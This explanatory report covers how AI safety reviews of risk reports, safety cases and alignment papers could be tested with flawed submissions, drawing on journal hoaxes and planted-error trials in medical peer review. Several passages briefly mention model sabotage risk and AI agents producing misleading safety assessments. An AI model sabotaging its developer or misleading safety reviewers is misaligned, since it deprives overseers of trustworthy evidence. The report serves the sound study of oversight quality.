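# Testing AI safety reviews with deliberately flawed submissions

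## What gets reviewed in AI safety, and what is a deliberately flawed submission?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems write documents about how dangerous those systems are and what keeps them safe. Colleagues in the same company, an outside evaluator, a government office or the referees of a scientific conference may then judge whether the claims in these documents are well supported. Their judgement can affect when a company releases a model or which safety methods other researchers build on.

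Little is known about how well AI safety review works. One way to find out is to give reviewers a document with a serious fault, without telling them about it, and see whether they notice. Journalists, researchers and government investigators have tested scientific journals and official approval bodies this way. Doing the same in AI safety first requires knowing which documents people review and how much the reviewers get to see.

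### Three kinds of document

In a dangerous-capability report, a developer or evaluator assesses whether a model can do things that could lead to large-scale harm, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon or automating AI research. Developers often include these findings in a risk report, which also covers the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote one in February 2026 and argued in one section that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section with the help of a non-public supplement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 staff members because its models had already reached the ceiling of most of its autonomy tests. In its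 original review, METR (2026) called the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests supported it. The model was already on the market by then, so the review did not affect the decision to release it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in nuclear power and aviation have written them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process: the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and then it goes to whoever makes the decision, such as the board or a regulator. Passing review is supposed to matter because the case informs the decision whether to go ahead.

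Practice in AI is looser. Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for its model Claude Opus 4.6 is a safety case in form, though it isn't called one. It examines eight ways the model's own actions could set up a catastrophe and concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report, and so did METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what an outside reviewer saw. METR had the complete text, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of the internal team's review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier pilot of the same exercise, METR (2025) had also interviewed key employees. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review but did not. Again the model had been in public use for weeks before the reviewers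 finished. Anthropic revised the report in response to their comments, but no release depended on the review.

Alignment papers are about how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or how to tell whether they do. For example, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Some alignment papers go to referees at machine learning conferences and journals, but many researchers only post theirs online. Referees, who are usually unpaid, read the text and perhaps an appendix with code or data. They rarely rerun experiments, and they do not interview the laboratory's staff. Accepted papers are published, and they affect particular models indirectly,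 when developers later cite the method or result as evidence in a safety case.

A "review" can mean anything from a few hours reading a PDF to weeks of correspondence with the people who did the work. Outsiders often cannot tell where in that range a given evaluation fell. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if the report left it out, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The average score was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

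### Who receives these documents in late 2026

Company teams and outside evaluators do most of the close reading, under agreements that the companies enter voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Government institutes mainly test models and write their own reports. Staufer and colleagues scored some of these reports, including evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The UK institute has no regulation to enforce, so a developer can ignore its findings.

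The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest claim to see such documents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks, and most of these developers have signed the Commission's voluntary code, which spells out how. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits them to giving the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. They may black out passages only where national security law requires it. The report must contain the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the results of all relevant evaluations, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. A reader can use these samples to check the developer's summary.

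The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the developer of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model itself decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version on time. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to act after release by demanding information and access to a model, imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or having a model withdrawn (European Commission, 2026). It still prefers to begin with technical talks.

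In the United States, the first frontier AI laws have come from the states. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of such models, normally every three months. The Office must review reports of serious safety incidents. It must also provide a confidential channel for the risk summaries and protect them, but the bill does not mention any duty to check their accuracy. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*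 (2026), and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A presidential order asks companies to show the federal government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). When Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* in October 2026, the administration had still not published the framework for doing so, and it was unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders cannot say what documents federal reviewers receive or what they do with them.

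### Kinds of flawed submission

A flawed submission is a document that someone gives to reviewers, knowing it contains a serious fault, to test the review. Three kinds recur in the literature on these tests, under various names.

In a fabricated submission, the data, the authors or the product do not exist. For example, an invented start-up might report that its model, Heron 2, answered 31% of 400 virology questions correctly, when neither the model nor the questions exist.

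A hollow submission reads well, but its evidence is irrelevant to its claim. For example, a developer might claim in a safety case that its model would not sabotage the company's code, but offer as evidence forty pages of genuine results on how politely the model refuses rude requests.

A planted error is a mistake that a tester deliberately inserts into an otherwise sound document. For example, a tester might take a good paper on detecting lies in a model's answers and change one line of the methods so that the researchers appear to have tuned their detector on the same examples they used to test it.

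Reviewers need different things to catch each of these flaws. A careful forger can make the Heron 2 report entirely consistent, so a referee can't detect the fabrication from the text alone. Someone has to ask for access to the model or look up the company. A reader can catch the problem with the politeness results without any access, by asking what politeness has to do with sabotage. An alert reader can also spot the altered methods line in the text, and can confirm it with access to the code. When reviewers miss a fabrication, then, the reason may be less how they read than what they were allowed to ask for.

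Faults of this sort also occur by accident. In the survey mentioned above, Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR caught the error. This is a point in the reviewers' favour, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults METR missed. A tester who inserts faults deliberately can count both the ones reviewers catch and the ones they miss.

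In many fields, later events can expose the flaws that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot safely rely on this, because the release of a dangerous system may be what exposes an over-optimistic safety assessment. If they are right, planting deliberate flaws is one of the few safe ways to learn how often reviewers overlook real ones.

### Why one rate is not enough

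The detection rate is the share of flawed submissions, or of planted errors, that reviewers catch. On its own, it is a poor measure of a reviewer's skill, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every flawed submission. The tester therefore also sends sound documents, called control submissions, through the same review and calculates the false alarm rate, which is the share of these that reviewers wrongly mark as flawed.

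| Reviewer | Flawed documents rejected | Sound documents rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tosses a coin | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 |
| Reads with care | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The first reviewer has a higher detection rate than the fourth, but the two columns together show that only the fourth can tell the two kinds of document apart.

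False alarms also matter more when flawed documents are rare. If five of 100 submissions are flawed, a reviewer who catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones will reject 23 documents, 19 of which are sound. A company that receives verdicts like these has some reason to ignore the reviewer.

Counting catches and misses is harder in AI safety than in this example, partly because reviewers do not simply accept or reject. METR called the evidence in the February risk report inadequate but agreed with the report's conclusion. If the report had been a hollow submission, the first verdict would look like a catch and the second like a miss. The verdict on the evidence seems fairer to score, since the evidence is where a hollow submission is flawed. But a busy executive may read only the verdict on the conclusion, so a tester would do well to record both and decide beforehand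 which one counts.

Sound documents to use as controls are also hard to find. METR agreed with the sabotage report's overall conclusion but found significant issues with the analytical rigour of three of Anthropic's four main claims. A real document used as a control will probably have weaknesses of its own, and a reviewer who points one out has not raised a false alarm.

### Covert and announced tests

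Reviewers in a covert test do not know they are being tested, while those in an announced test have agreed beforehand that some submissions may be flawed, without knowing which. A covert test gives a more realistic picture of how reviewers normally behave. An announced test avoids deceiving them, but the warning probably makes them more suspicious. That would tend to raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so the detection rate probably overstates everyday performance.

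Covert tests are easy to run on a journal, where a stranger can submit a manuscript through a web form, but would be much harder to run on the closest reviews in AI safety. METR's reviewers shared a Slack channel with Anthropic's staff, and some of their questions took several rounds of messages to settle. Reviewers working this way would detect a forged report unless people at the developer joined in the deception and kept inventing answers. A developer that planted flaws in its published risk documents to test reviewers could also violate California's rule on false statements.

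As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a covert test of an AI safety review body, whether a company's internal team, an outside evaluator, a government institute or the EU AI Office. A company may have tested its own reviewers this way without publishing the result. Covert tests of scientific journals have a much longer public record.

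## What did hoax papers sent to journals show?

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported that he had sent a fake cancer paper to 304 scientific journals and that 157 had accepted it. Five years later, three critics of gender studies and related fields revealed that they had written 20 papers they considered absurd or unethical, and that journals had accepted seven. In peer review, a journal asks other specialists to judge a manuscript before publication. The results support narrower conclusions about this process than those of some commentators, who took the hoaxes as proof that peer review is a sham, at least in the fields concerned.

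### How Bohannon built his paper

Open-access journals are free to read, and many charge the author a fee when they accept a paper. Bohannon became interested in them through Aline Noutcha, a Nigerian biologist who had submitted a study of mosquitoes to one such journal, believing that publication was free. The journal accepted the study and then asked her for $150. Bohannon decided to test journals of this kind on a large scale, and described the results in Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*

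Every version of Bohannon's paper claimed that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of a type of cancer cell. A computer program filled in the names of the molecule, lichen and cell, so each journal got a different text with the same data and conclusions. The authors and their institutions, such as Ocorrafoo Cobange of the Wassee Institute of Medicine in Asmara, were fictitious. Harvard biologists who read a draft thought fluent English might look suspicious coming from these authors, so Bohannon ran the text through Google Translate into French and back, then corrected the worst mistakes.

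Referees could not have told from the text of this fabricated submission that nobody had done the experiments, but they could have seen other faults in it. According to the caption of the first graph, the molecule's effect depends on the dose. The graph shows the same modest effect at every dose, although the strongest is 100,000 times the weakest. The methods section explains why. The molecule was dissolved in a liquid containing a lot of ethanol, which is toxic to cells, and the comparison cells did not get that liquid, so the experiment as described measured the effect of the ethanol.

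A second experiment was supposed to show that the molecule makes cancer cells more sensitive to radiation, but the comparison cells received no radiation. The paper ends by recommending the molecule as a promising new drug, apparently before any clinical trials.

The Harvard biologists helped Bohannon adjust these faults. The data in early drafts were so strange that they looked like a possible discovery, so he toned them down to ordinary mistakes that a competent reviewer should catch.

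Bohannon took his targets from two lists. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) aims to list credible journals, and had 8,250 entries in October 2012. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado, kept a list of 181 publishers he considered "predatory", for reasons such as undisclosed charges or an unclear editorial structure. Bohannon kept only the directory's English-language journals with standard fees, and only publishers from either list that had a suitable science journal. He also dropped a few publishers that charged on submission. That left 304 publishers: 167 from the directory, 121 from Beall's list and 16 from both. He sent each publisher one paper, submitting it to whichever of its journals best fitted the subject.

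Bohannon followed the same procedure with every journal. If an editor rejected the paper, Bohannon stopped. If the journal asked for changes to the layout, he made them. If a reviewer raised one of the serious scientific problems, Bohannon sent back a version with more photographs of lichen and more detail on the methods, but left the fatal flaws in. Once a journal accepted the paper, he wrote that he had discovered an embarrassing mistake and withdrew it.

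### How many journals accepted it

When the article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 29 seemed to be defunct, and 20 were still considering it. The acceptance rate depends on which of these 49 journals are counted.

| Journals counted | Number | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All journals that were sent the paper | 304 | 157 | 52% |
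| Leaving out the defunct ones | 275 | 157 | 57% |
| Only those that reached a decision | 255 | 157 | 62% |

The first figure understates the acceptance rate because it counts 29 abandoned websites as journals that resisted the hoax. Bohannon based his analysis on the 255 journals that reached a decision. The 20 undecided journals could not have changed the rate much. Among working journals, it would have been 64% if all 20 had eventually accepted and 57% if all had refused.

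Each of these figures is a share of publishers, so it is weak evidence of the share of scientific papers that get poor review. Hindawi, which published more than 25,000 articles a year in 559 journals, counted the same as a publisher with a handful of papers. Two Hindawi journals rejected the hoax. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, had earlier surveyed fee-charging journals in the directory and found that 78% of their articles were in journals covered by at least one of two major citation indexes. The typical paper therefore probably got better review than the typical journal offered.

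Among publishers that completed the process, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory. So Beall's list picked out publishers that were worse at reviewing, but being in the directory was a poor guarantee of good review. At the time, the directory's staff vetted journals using information from the publishers themselves.

A single rejection doesn't show that a publisher reviews papers properly, since an editor may have disliked the topic or the English. Phil Davis therefore went too far when he concluded, in a Scholarly Kitchen post on the sting, that Beall was falsely accusing nearly one publisher in five on appearances alone.

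Journals on a more selective list rejected the paper far more often. Another commenter, apparently on the staff of the citation index Web of Science, reported that the index covered three of the 157 journals that accepted the paper and 36 of the 98 that rejected it. By that count, 92% of the indexed journals rejected the paper, compared with 29% of the others.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

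Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, only 106 showed any sign of having reviewed the paper. Of those, 70% accepted it, compared with about 56% of the rest. The gap probably arose because editors who saw the faults rejected the paper without sending it for review, so reviewers only received it where an editor had already let it through, and not because review made acceptance more likely. Most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language.

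Reviewers recognised at least one of the scientific problems in 36 of the 304 submissions. Editors accepted 16 of those 36 papers anyway.

This makes it hard to give a single detection rate for the sting. Counting every rejection as a catch gives a rate of 38% of the papers that received a decision, while counting only written scientific criticism gives 12% of all submissions. At most 20 journals both received such criticism and rejected the paper. The other 78 or more rejections have no review on record that identified the faults, though some of those editors probably noticed the faults and felt no need to explain.

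The 157 acceptances also had different causes. In 141 cases no reviewer had recorded a scientific objection, so the journal had either missed the faults or never looked for them. In the other 16, a reviewer had objected and the journal accepted the paper anyway, so better reviewers would not have helped. Some editors may have assumed that the revised version, with its extra detail and lichen photographs, had dealt with the criticism, and others may not have cared. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* describes an editor who, when "Cobange" told him that the paper was fatally flawed and should be retracted, replied that a correction would be enough.

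Failures to act are a particular worry in AI safety, where reviewers often have no power over the decision. METR told Anthropic that the evidence in its February risk report was inadequate, but the model was already on sale by then. A test that recorded only whether METR noticed the problem would not have shown that the warning came after the release.

### The journals Bohannon did not test

The main objection to the sting was that Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, which readers or libraries pay for. Without them, the sting could not test whether open-access journals are worse. Bohannon told Retraction Watch that he had considered including them, but that they often take months or more than a year to decide, and he could not see how to get a representative sample. He said the article made no claim about how the two kinds compare.

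Some critics thought the article implied a comparison with subscription journals anyway. One commenter on the Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that the article, the press release and even the web address of the data all presented the problem as one of open access, in a magazine that relies on subscriptions. The commenter also objected to the use of Beall's list, since a sample from a list of suspected bad publishers is bound to include bad publishers. This is a fair criticism of the overall 62% acceptance rate, but it applies less to the 45% rate for the directory, which was meant to list good journals.

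Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting" and Pre-Green Fee-Based Fool's Gold*, agreed that a fair comparison would need subscription journals, perhaps matched for age and standing. But he expected that fee-charging journals would still accept more of the fakes, because they earn money by accepting papers. He proposed charging for each round of review whatever the outcome, so that journals would earn as much from a rejection as from an acceptance. David Roos, the biologist who had brought Noutcha's case to *Science*, strongly suspected that subscription journals would have done just as badly, but nobody in this exchange had data to settle the question.

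Bohannon could have partly tested Harnad's explanation without any subscription journals. He dropped a few publishers because they charged on submission, which meant they had less to gain from accepting a bad paper. If he had sent them the paper and they had rejected it more often than the rest, that would have been some evidence that charging on acceptance was the problem, although a handful of journals could not have shown much.

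He also sent no control submissions, though the critics said less about this. Without them, the 98 rejections may reflect good judgement or just a high rejection rate. The acceptances are easier to interpret, because no journal that claims to check the science should publish this paper, however many others it accepts.

The sting showed that many journals promised peer review but gave little or none, and that some ignored the criticism they had asked for. Those findings don't require a comparison group. The sting did not show that open access was the cause, because that would require one.

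### The grievance studies affair

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal set the model for many later hoaxes when he got *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal without peer review, to publish a deliberately nonsensical article about quantum gravity. A year later, according to *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax* (al-Gharbi, 2018), Sokal wrote that the hoax proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty when they printed a physics article they could not understand and did not ask anyone who could.

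James Lindsay, a mathematician, and Peter Boghossian, a philosopher, tried something similar in 2017 with a paper claiming, among other things, that the penis is conceptually to blame for climate change. It appeared in a journal that charged authors to publish and, as the two later conceded, had very lax standards. Critics pointed out that its publication there was weak evidence about gender studies. So Lindsay and Boghossian tried again on a larger scale, joined by Helen Pluckrose, a writer with a background in literature.

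*Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship*, published in Areo in 2018, sets out the hoaxers' rules. They would aim for well-ranked, peer-reviewed journals, pay no fees, and admit a paper was a hoax if an editor or reviewer asked. They targeted fields such as gender studies, fat studies and critical race theory, which they called "grievance studies" because they thought these fields put political complaints ahead of truth.

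The hoaxers had expected respected journals to publish obvious hoaxes, but by November 2017 they had concluded that they were mistaken. They then began to read the literature closely, cite it properly and learn from the reviews. They still started each paper from a conclusion they found ridiculous or immoral and supported it with real citations.

In the most famous hoax paper, a fictitious researcher named Helen Wilson claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours in the dog parks of Portland, Oregon, recording how dogs mounted each other and how their owners reacted. She also claimed to have inspected the genitals of just under 10,000 dogs. The paper called dog parks "rape-condoning spaces" and drew lessons for changing men's behaviour. *Gender, Place and Culture* published it and chose it as one of 12 lead articles for the journal's 25th anniversary.

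The authors wrote 20 papers in ten months. When they stopped, the papers had got this far:

| Status | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted and published online | 4 |
| Accepted but not yet published | 3 |
| Revised and resubmitted, awaiting a decision | 2 |
| Under first review at the current journal | 1 |
| Rejected or sent back, with no time to resubmit | 4 |
| Abandoned | 6 |

The hoaxers had to stop early because people outside the journals became suspicious. A Twitter account that mocks poor scholarship drew attention to the dog park paper. According to al-Gharbi, a reporter then looked for other scholars at Wilson's supposed institute and found none. She also contacted programmes offering the doctorate Wilson claimed, and none could confirm that Wilson had been a student. The authors confessed once *The Wall Street Journal* took an interest, and they went public in October 2018. Boghossian's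 university later ruled that he had needed ethics approval, a ruling the authors dispute in Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019).

They concluded that in the fields they had targeted, "we can say almost any politically fashionable thing we want". They also wrote that most scholarship is sound, and that the project did not show that academia as a whole, or every scholar who studies gender or race, is corrupt.

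### How reviewers changed the papers

The hoaxers thought the reviews revealed more than the acceptances, and complained that reviewers often pushed them to be more political and less careful. Some of the comments support this. One reviewer for *Fat Studies* objected to the phrase "final frontier" because it implied colonial expansion, and a reviewer for *Sexuality and Culture* contributed a new concept, "transhysteria".

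Other reviewers asked for better work. One paper reported a statistical study of four men who had watched more than 2,000 hours of pornography. The authors wanted to see whether a journal would let them override ambiguous statistics with a political reading of the men's comments. A reviewer for *Porn Studies* told them to remove the numbers because statistics on four people are meaningless. The authors largely dropped the idea, so the next version mostly lacked the flaw they had planned to test.

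The sociologist Lagerspetz (2020) went through the manuscripts and letters that the hoaxers had put online and found 37 reviews of 11 manuscripts. The reviews averaged about 1,000 words each and made 97 suggestions for further reading in total. The hoaxers published only the final version of each paper, but the correspondence shows that some papers had changed a great deal. One reviewer wrote that authors seldom took comments so seriously. In Lagerspetz's view, the project mainly tested how well three people from neighbouring disciplines could learn to write acceptable papers with reviewers teaching them. His longer paper, *"The Grievance Studies Affair" Project* (2020), says that the line between a hoax and a seriously written paper gradually blurred.

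The dog park paper's reviewers rightly asked for more detail about its methods and data, but the hoaxers responded by inventing some.

### What the critics found

Lagerspetz counted 28 submissions and 21 final decisions, seven of them acceptances. One of the seven accepted papers was a rambling poetic monologue that a poetry therapy journal took without peer review. Lindsay later said there had been 48 attempts at 29 journals. Lagerspetz thinks this total includes early failures that the project's website left out.

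Journals had accepted seven of the 20 papers (35%), but perhaps only seven of the 48 submissions (15%). The two rates are consistent, because with a 15% chance at each attempt and an average of 2.4 attempts per paper, about a third of the papers would be accepted somewhere. The lower rate is a better measure of how the journals performed, though it is somewhat unfair to the hoaxers because it includes attempts from before they had learned what reviewers wanted. Even so, al-Gharbi seems right that a 15% rate is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost anything will pass.

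Lagerspetz also compared the journals' impact factors, which measure how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. The average was 0.891 for journals that accepted a paper and 1.583 for those that rejected one. He concluded that more prestigious journals were more likely to reject the papers. But prestigious journals often reject more submissions of every kind, so this doesn't show that their reviewers were better at spotting nonsense.

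Invented data seems to have helped papers get accepted. By one later count, five of the 20 papers reported made-up data and three of those were accepted, compared with four of the other 15. These numbers are so small that, even if data had made no difference, three or more of the five would have been accepted about one time in five. But there is good reason to expect the effect, since invented results can look as solid on the page as real ones. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), who taught or studied in the gender studies department at the London School of Economics, made this point about a paper on the Hooters restaurant chain that was supposedly based on 99 visits and more than 600 pages of field notes. They asked why an editor would have considered the paper worthless if that had been true.

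Critics objected most to the project's lack of a comparison group. Al-Gharbi notes that social scientists had been sending disguised papers to journals since at least 1975, usually with a control group, and that they usually withdrew the papers before publication. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian sent no serious papers and tried no unrelated fields. The sociologist Gabriel Rossman, whom al-Gharbi quotes, came closest to making a comparison. He noted that sociology journals had rejected all six papers they received, while gender and cultural studies journals had accepted or invited revisions to 11 of 15. Rossman took this to mean that the problem was in the "studies" fields. Al-Gharbi thought the three might instead have known less about how to write sociology.

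The psychologist Geoff Cole has criticised the project in several articles. Cole (2020), in *Why the "Hoax" Paper of Baldwin (2018) Should Be Reinstated*, defended a retracted paper that proposed "fat bodybuilding" as a sport. He argued that "ludicrous" is a matter of opinion, and that a paper's ideas should be judged on their merits, whatever its authors privately believe. He also gave an example of how the hoaxers used reviewers' trust. One of their papers told readers that the study was mostly qualitative and did not use rigorous statistics, but the hoaxers later cited its "incredibly implausible statistics" as something reviewers had let through.

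Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian replied in *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated* (2021). In the abstract, they agreed that the papers should not count as hoaxes and that the retracted one should be reinstated, but defended their methods. In further remarks quoted in Cole's *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time* (2021), they compared themselves to security testers who try to get fake passports past border guards. They said the data were so preposterous that reviewers should have objected, and that they had not written serious papers for comparison because rigorous work takes months.

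Cole answered that border guards are looking for fakes, whereas reviewers assume that authors are honest. He also didn't find the data preposterous, because ten dogs an hour is not many and other researchers had published a real study of dogs mating, carried out over a similar period. He mainly complained that the authors had never checked whether anyone else found their ideas absurd. When he and a colleague showed 400 members of the public a short statement of the case for fat bodybuilding, only 9.8% called it ludicrous. However, the statement was the authors' own summary and left out the paper's odder claims, such as that fat bodybuilding is already a sport. The survey shows that the central idea was less outrageous than the authors had claimed, but not that the paper was good.

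### The *Mein Kampf* papers

The claim that attracted the most attention was that a feminist social work journal had accepted a rewritten chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The hoaxers described the paper as part of a chapter with fashionable buzzwords switched in. In an interview, Lindsay said they had replaced "our movement" or "party" with "intersectional feminism".

*A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (Cole, 2023) checked this against the text. One plagiarism checker found 0.2% similarity and another found none. "Intersectional feminism" appears only four times in the paper, never where Hitler had written "party" or "our movement". The authors also said they had replaced "Jews" with white people or whiteness in another paper, which a sociology journal rejected. Cole found that only one of that paper's 211 uses of "White" clearly followed a passage in Hitler.

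Plagiarism software looks for shared wording, so these results rule out a simple swap of words but not a loose paraphrase. Lindsay had also described the accepted paper as a loose reworking, saying that they had turned Hitler's 14-point plan into eight points and added theory around it. Cole found five ideas that the two texts share, but many political programmes contain ideas of this kind, such as the need to avoid half-measures. Al-Gharbi, citing an essay by a historian of Nazism, adds that the hoaxers had chosen one of the least racist and ideological parts of the book. The journal had accepted a call for feminist solidarity that borrowed parts of its structure from Hitler's book, not a statement of his views with the names changed.

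Cole found similar exaggerations elsewhere. The authors said that one paper, which no journal accepted, recommended making white students sit on the floor in chains. The paper actually describes inviting students to wear light chains in an exercise they could refuse. The "dog training" for men in the dog park paper was a metaphor, as the paper states more than once. Cole guesses that the authors misremembered their own papers while rushing to publish their account.

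If he is right about the contents, some of what the authors counted as failures of review were not failures, because the reviewers had approved a milder paper than the one the public heard about.

### What the hoaxes can tell AI safety

Bohannon's sting is the more useful of the two large projects for someone planning a test, mainly because the fault he planted stayed the same. Anyone can check that the comparison cells got no ethanol, and the error remained in every revised version. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian relied on their own sense of what was absurd and rewrote their papers to please the reviewers, so it is often unclear what fault an accepted paper still contained. Their project shows in far more detail how a manuscript changes during review, but it can't show how often reviewers in these fields miss serious faults, or whether politics was the reason. Sokal's single article could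 show only that a journal might accept a hoax paper.

A company's safety report also changes during review, as Anthropic's sabotage report did after METR commented on it. If testers hid a fault in such a report and the reviewers' questions led the company to remove it, the review might count as a success even if nobody had pointed to the fault. Testers would have to decide beforehand whether it does.

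The acceptance rates don't carry over to AI safety reviews. Many of Bohannon's journals appear to have been businesses that sold publication, which has little in common with METR's careful reading of a risk report. Harnad's explanation may carry over better. A review is likely to suffer if the reviewer's income depends on a favourable verdict, whether the document is a cancer paper or a safety case. Outsiders can seldom check for this in AI, because evaluation reports contain so little about how companies choose and pay their evaluators.

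Journals in both projects sometimes asked good questions and got false answers. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, was the only one to raise the ethics of Bohannon's study, including the missing documentation on the animals that had supplied the cells. It checked these points with the fictitious authors before sending the paper to reviewers, who rejected it on its science. The dog park reviewers asked about methods and were given made-up answers. A reporter exposed Helen Wilson by contacting universities that had no reason to lie for her. METR's reviewers could also question Anthropic, and an honest company's answers are valuable. But if a company wanted to deceive them, they would need some evidence that it did not control, such as their own tests of the model.

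## How many planted errors do expert reviewers find?

When researchers have planted serious errors in a paper and sent it to medical journal reviewers, the reviewers have typically mentioned between a quarter and a third of the errors. In the largest of these trials, most reviewers still recommended rejecting the paper.

In a planted-error trial, many reviewers read the same text, and researchers check each review against a list of known errors, often graded as major or minor. This shows which errors reviewers miss and how much reviewers differ. The researchers can also divide the reviewers at random and change one thing, such as whether they have had training. In his hoax, by contrast, Bohannon got one answer from each journal and usually could not tell what had led to it.

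These trials assess only the reviewer's report, though. If an editor ignores a good review, as some did in Bohannon's sting, the review still counts as a success.

### Nine major errors in every paper

The largest trial took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training makes reviewers better. They took three published papers, each describing a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that reviewers from any branch of medicine could judge them. With the original authors' permission, the team removed the names, changed the titles and locations, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper.

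About half of the 1,256 reviewers the team considered agreed to take part, and the team randomly divided 607 of them into three groups. One group was offered a full-day workshop, another received similar material to study at home, and the third had no training. The team asked everyone to review the first paper before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third some months later. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, and the journal did not pay them. They spent a little under two hours on each paper on average, according to figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a later analysis that pooled several trials.

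Two researchers counted the major errors mentioned in each review, without knowing which group the reviewer belonged to. Their counts agreed closely, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Editors' ratings of the overall quality of the same reviews agreed less closely, at 0.65.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. The slight rise is poor evidence that reviewers improve with practice, because two of the three groups had received training by the second paper, and the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper were worse than average at finding errors.

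Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they reported. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had had a 29% chance of mentioning each error, independently of the other errors, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. So some reviewers must have been more skilled than others, or tried harder, or written down more of what they noticed.

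In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, where something other than chance influenced who got which treatment, so the groups may have differed from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors in a study's context, which usually means why it was needed and how it relates to earlier work.

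### Sharper or just harsher?

Training helped a little. On the second paper, trained reviewers found up to one more major error than untrained ones. By the third paper, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for the reviewers' initial performance.

| Paper and reviewers | Major errors found, of nine | Recommended rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First paper, reviewers who then dropped out | 2.11 | 58% |
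| First paper, reviewers who continued | 2.67 | 70% |
| Second paper, no training | 2.13 | 76% |
| Second paper, workshop | 2.96 | 84% |
| Second paper, home study | 3.14 | 92% |
| Third paper, no training | 2.71 | 74% |
| Third paper, home study | 3.37 | 91% |

The effect on recommendations lasted longer than the effect on finding errors. Reviewers who had studied at home were still much more likely than untrained ones to reject the third paper. They may have become better judges, or the training may have taught them to be severe. The trial can't distinguish the two, because every paper in it deserved rejection. Schroter and colleagues had the original papers and could have sent them to some reviewers as control submissions, which would have given at least a rough false alarm rate.

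About four in five of the reviewers who answered a questionnaire about the training thought it would improve their reviews. But editors rated the home-study group's reviews of the second paper only 0.29 points higher than the untrained group's on a five-point scale. The team had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor.

Other research on short training is no more encouraging. *Impact of interventions* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no overall effect on review quality, although results varied widely between trials. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers were.

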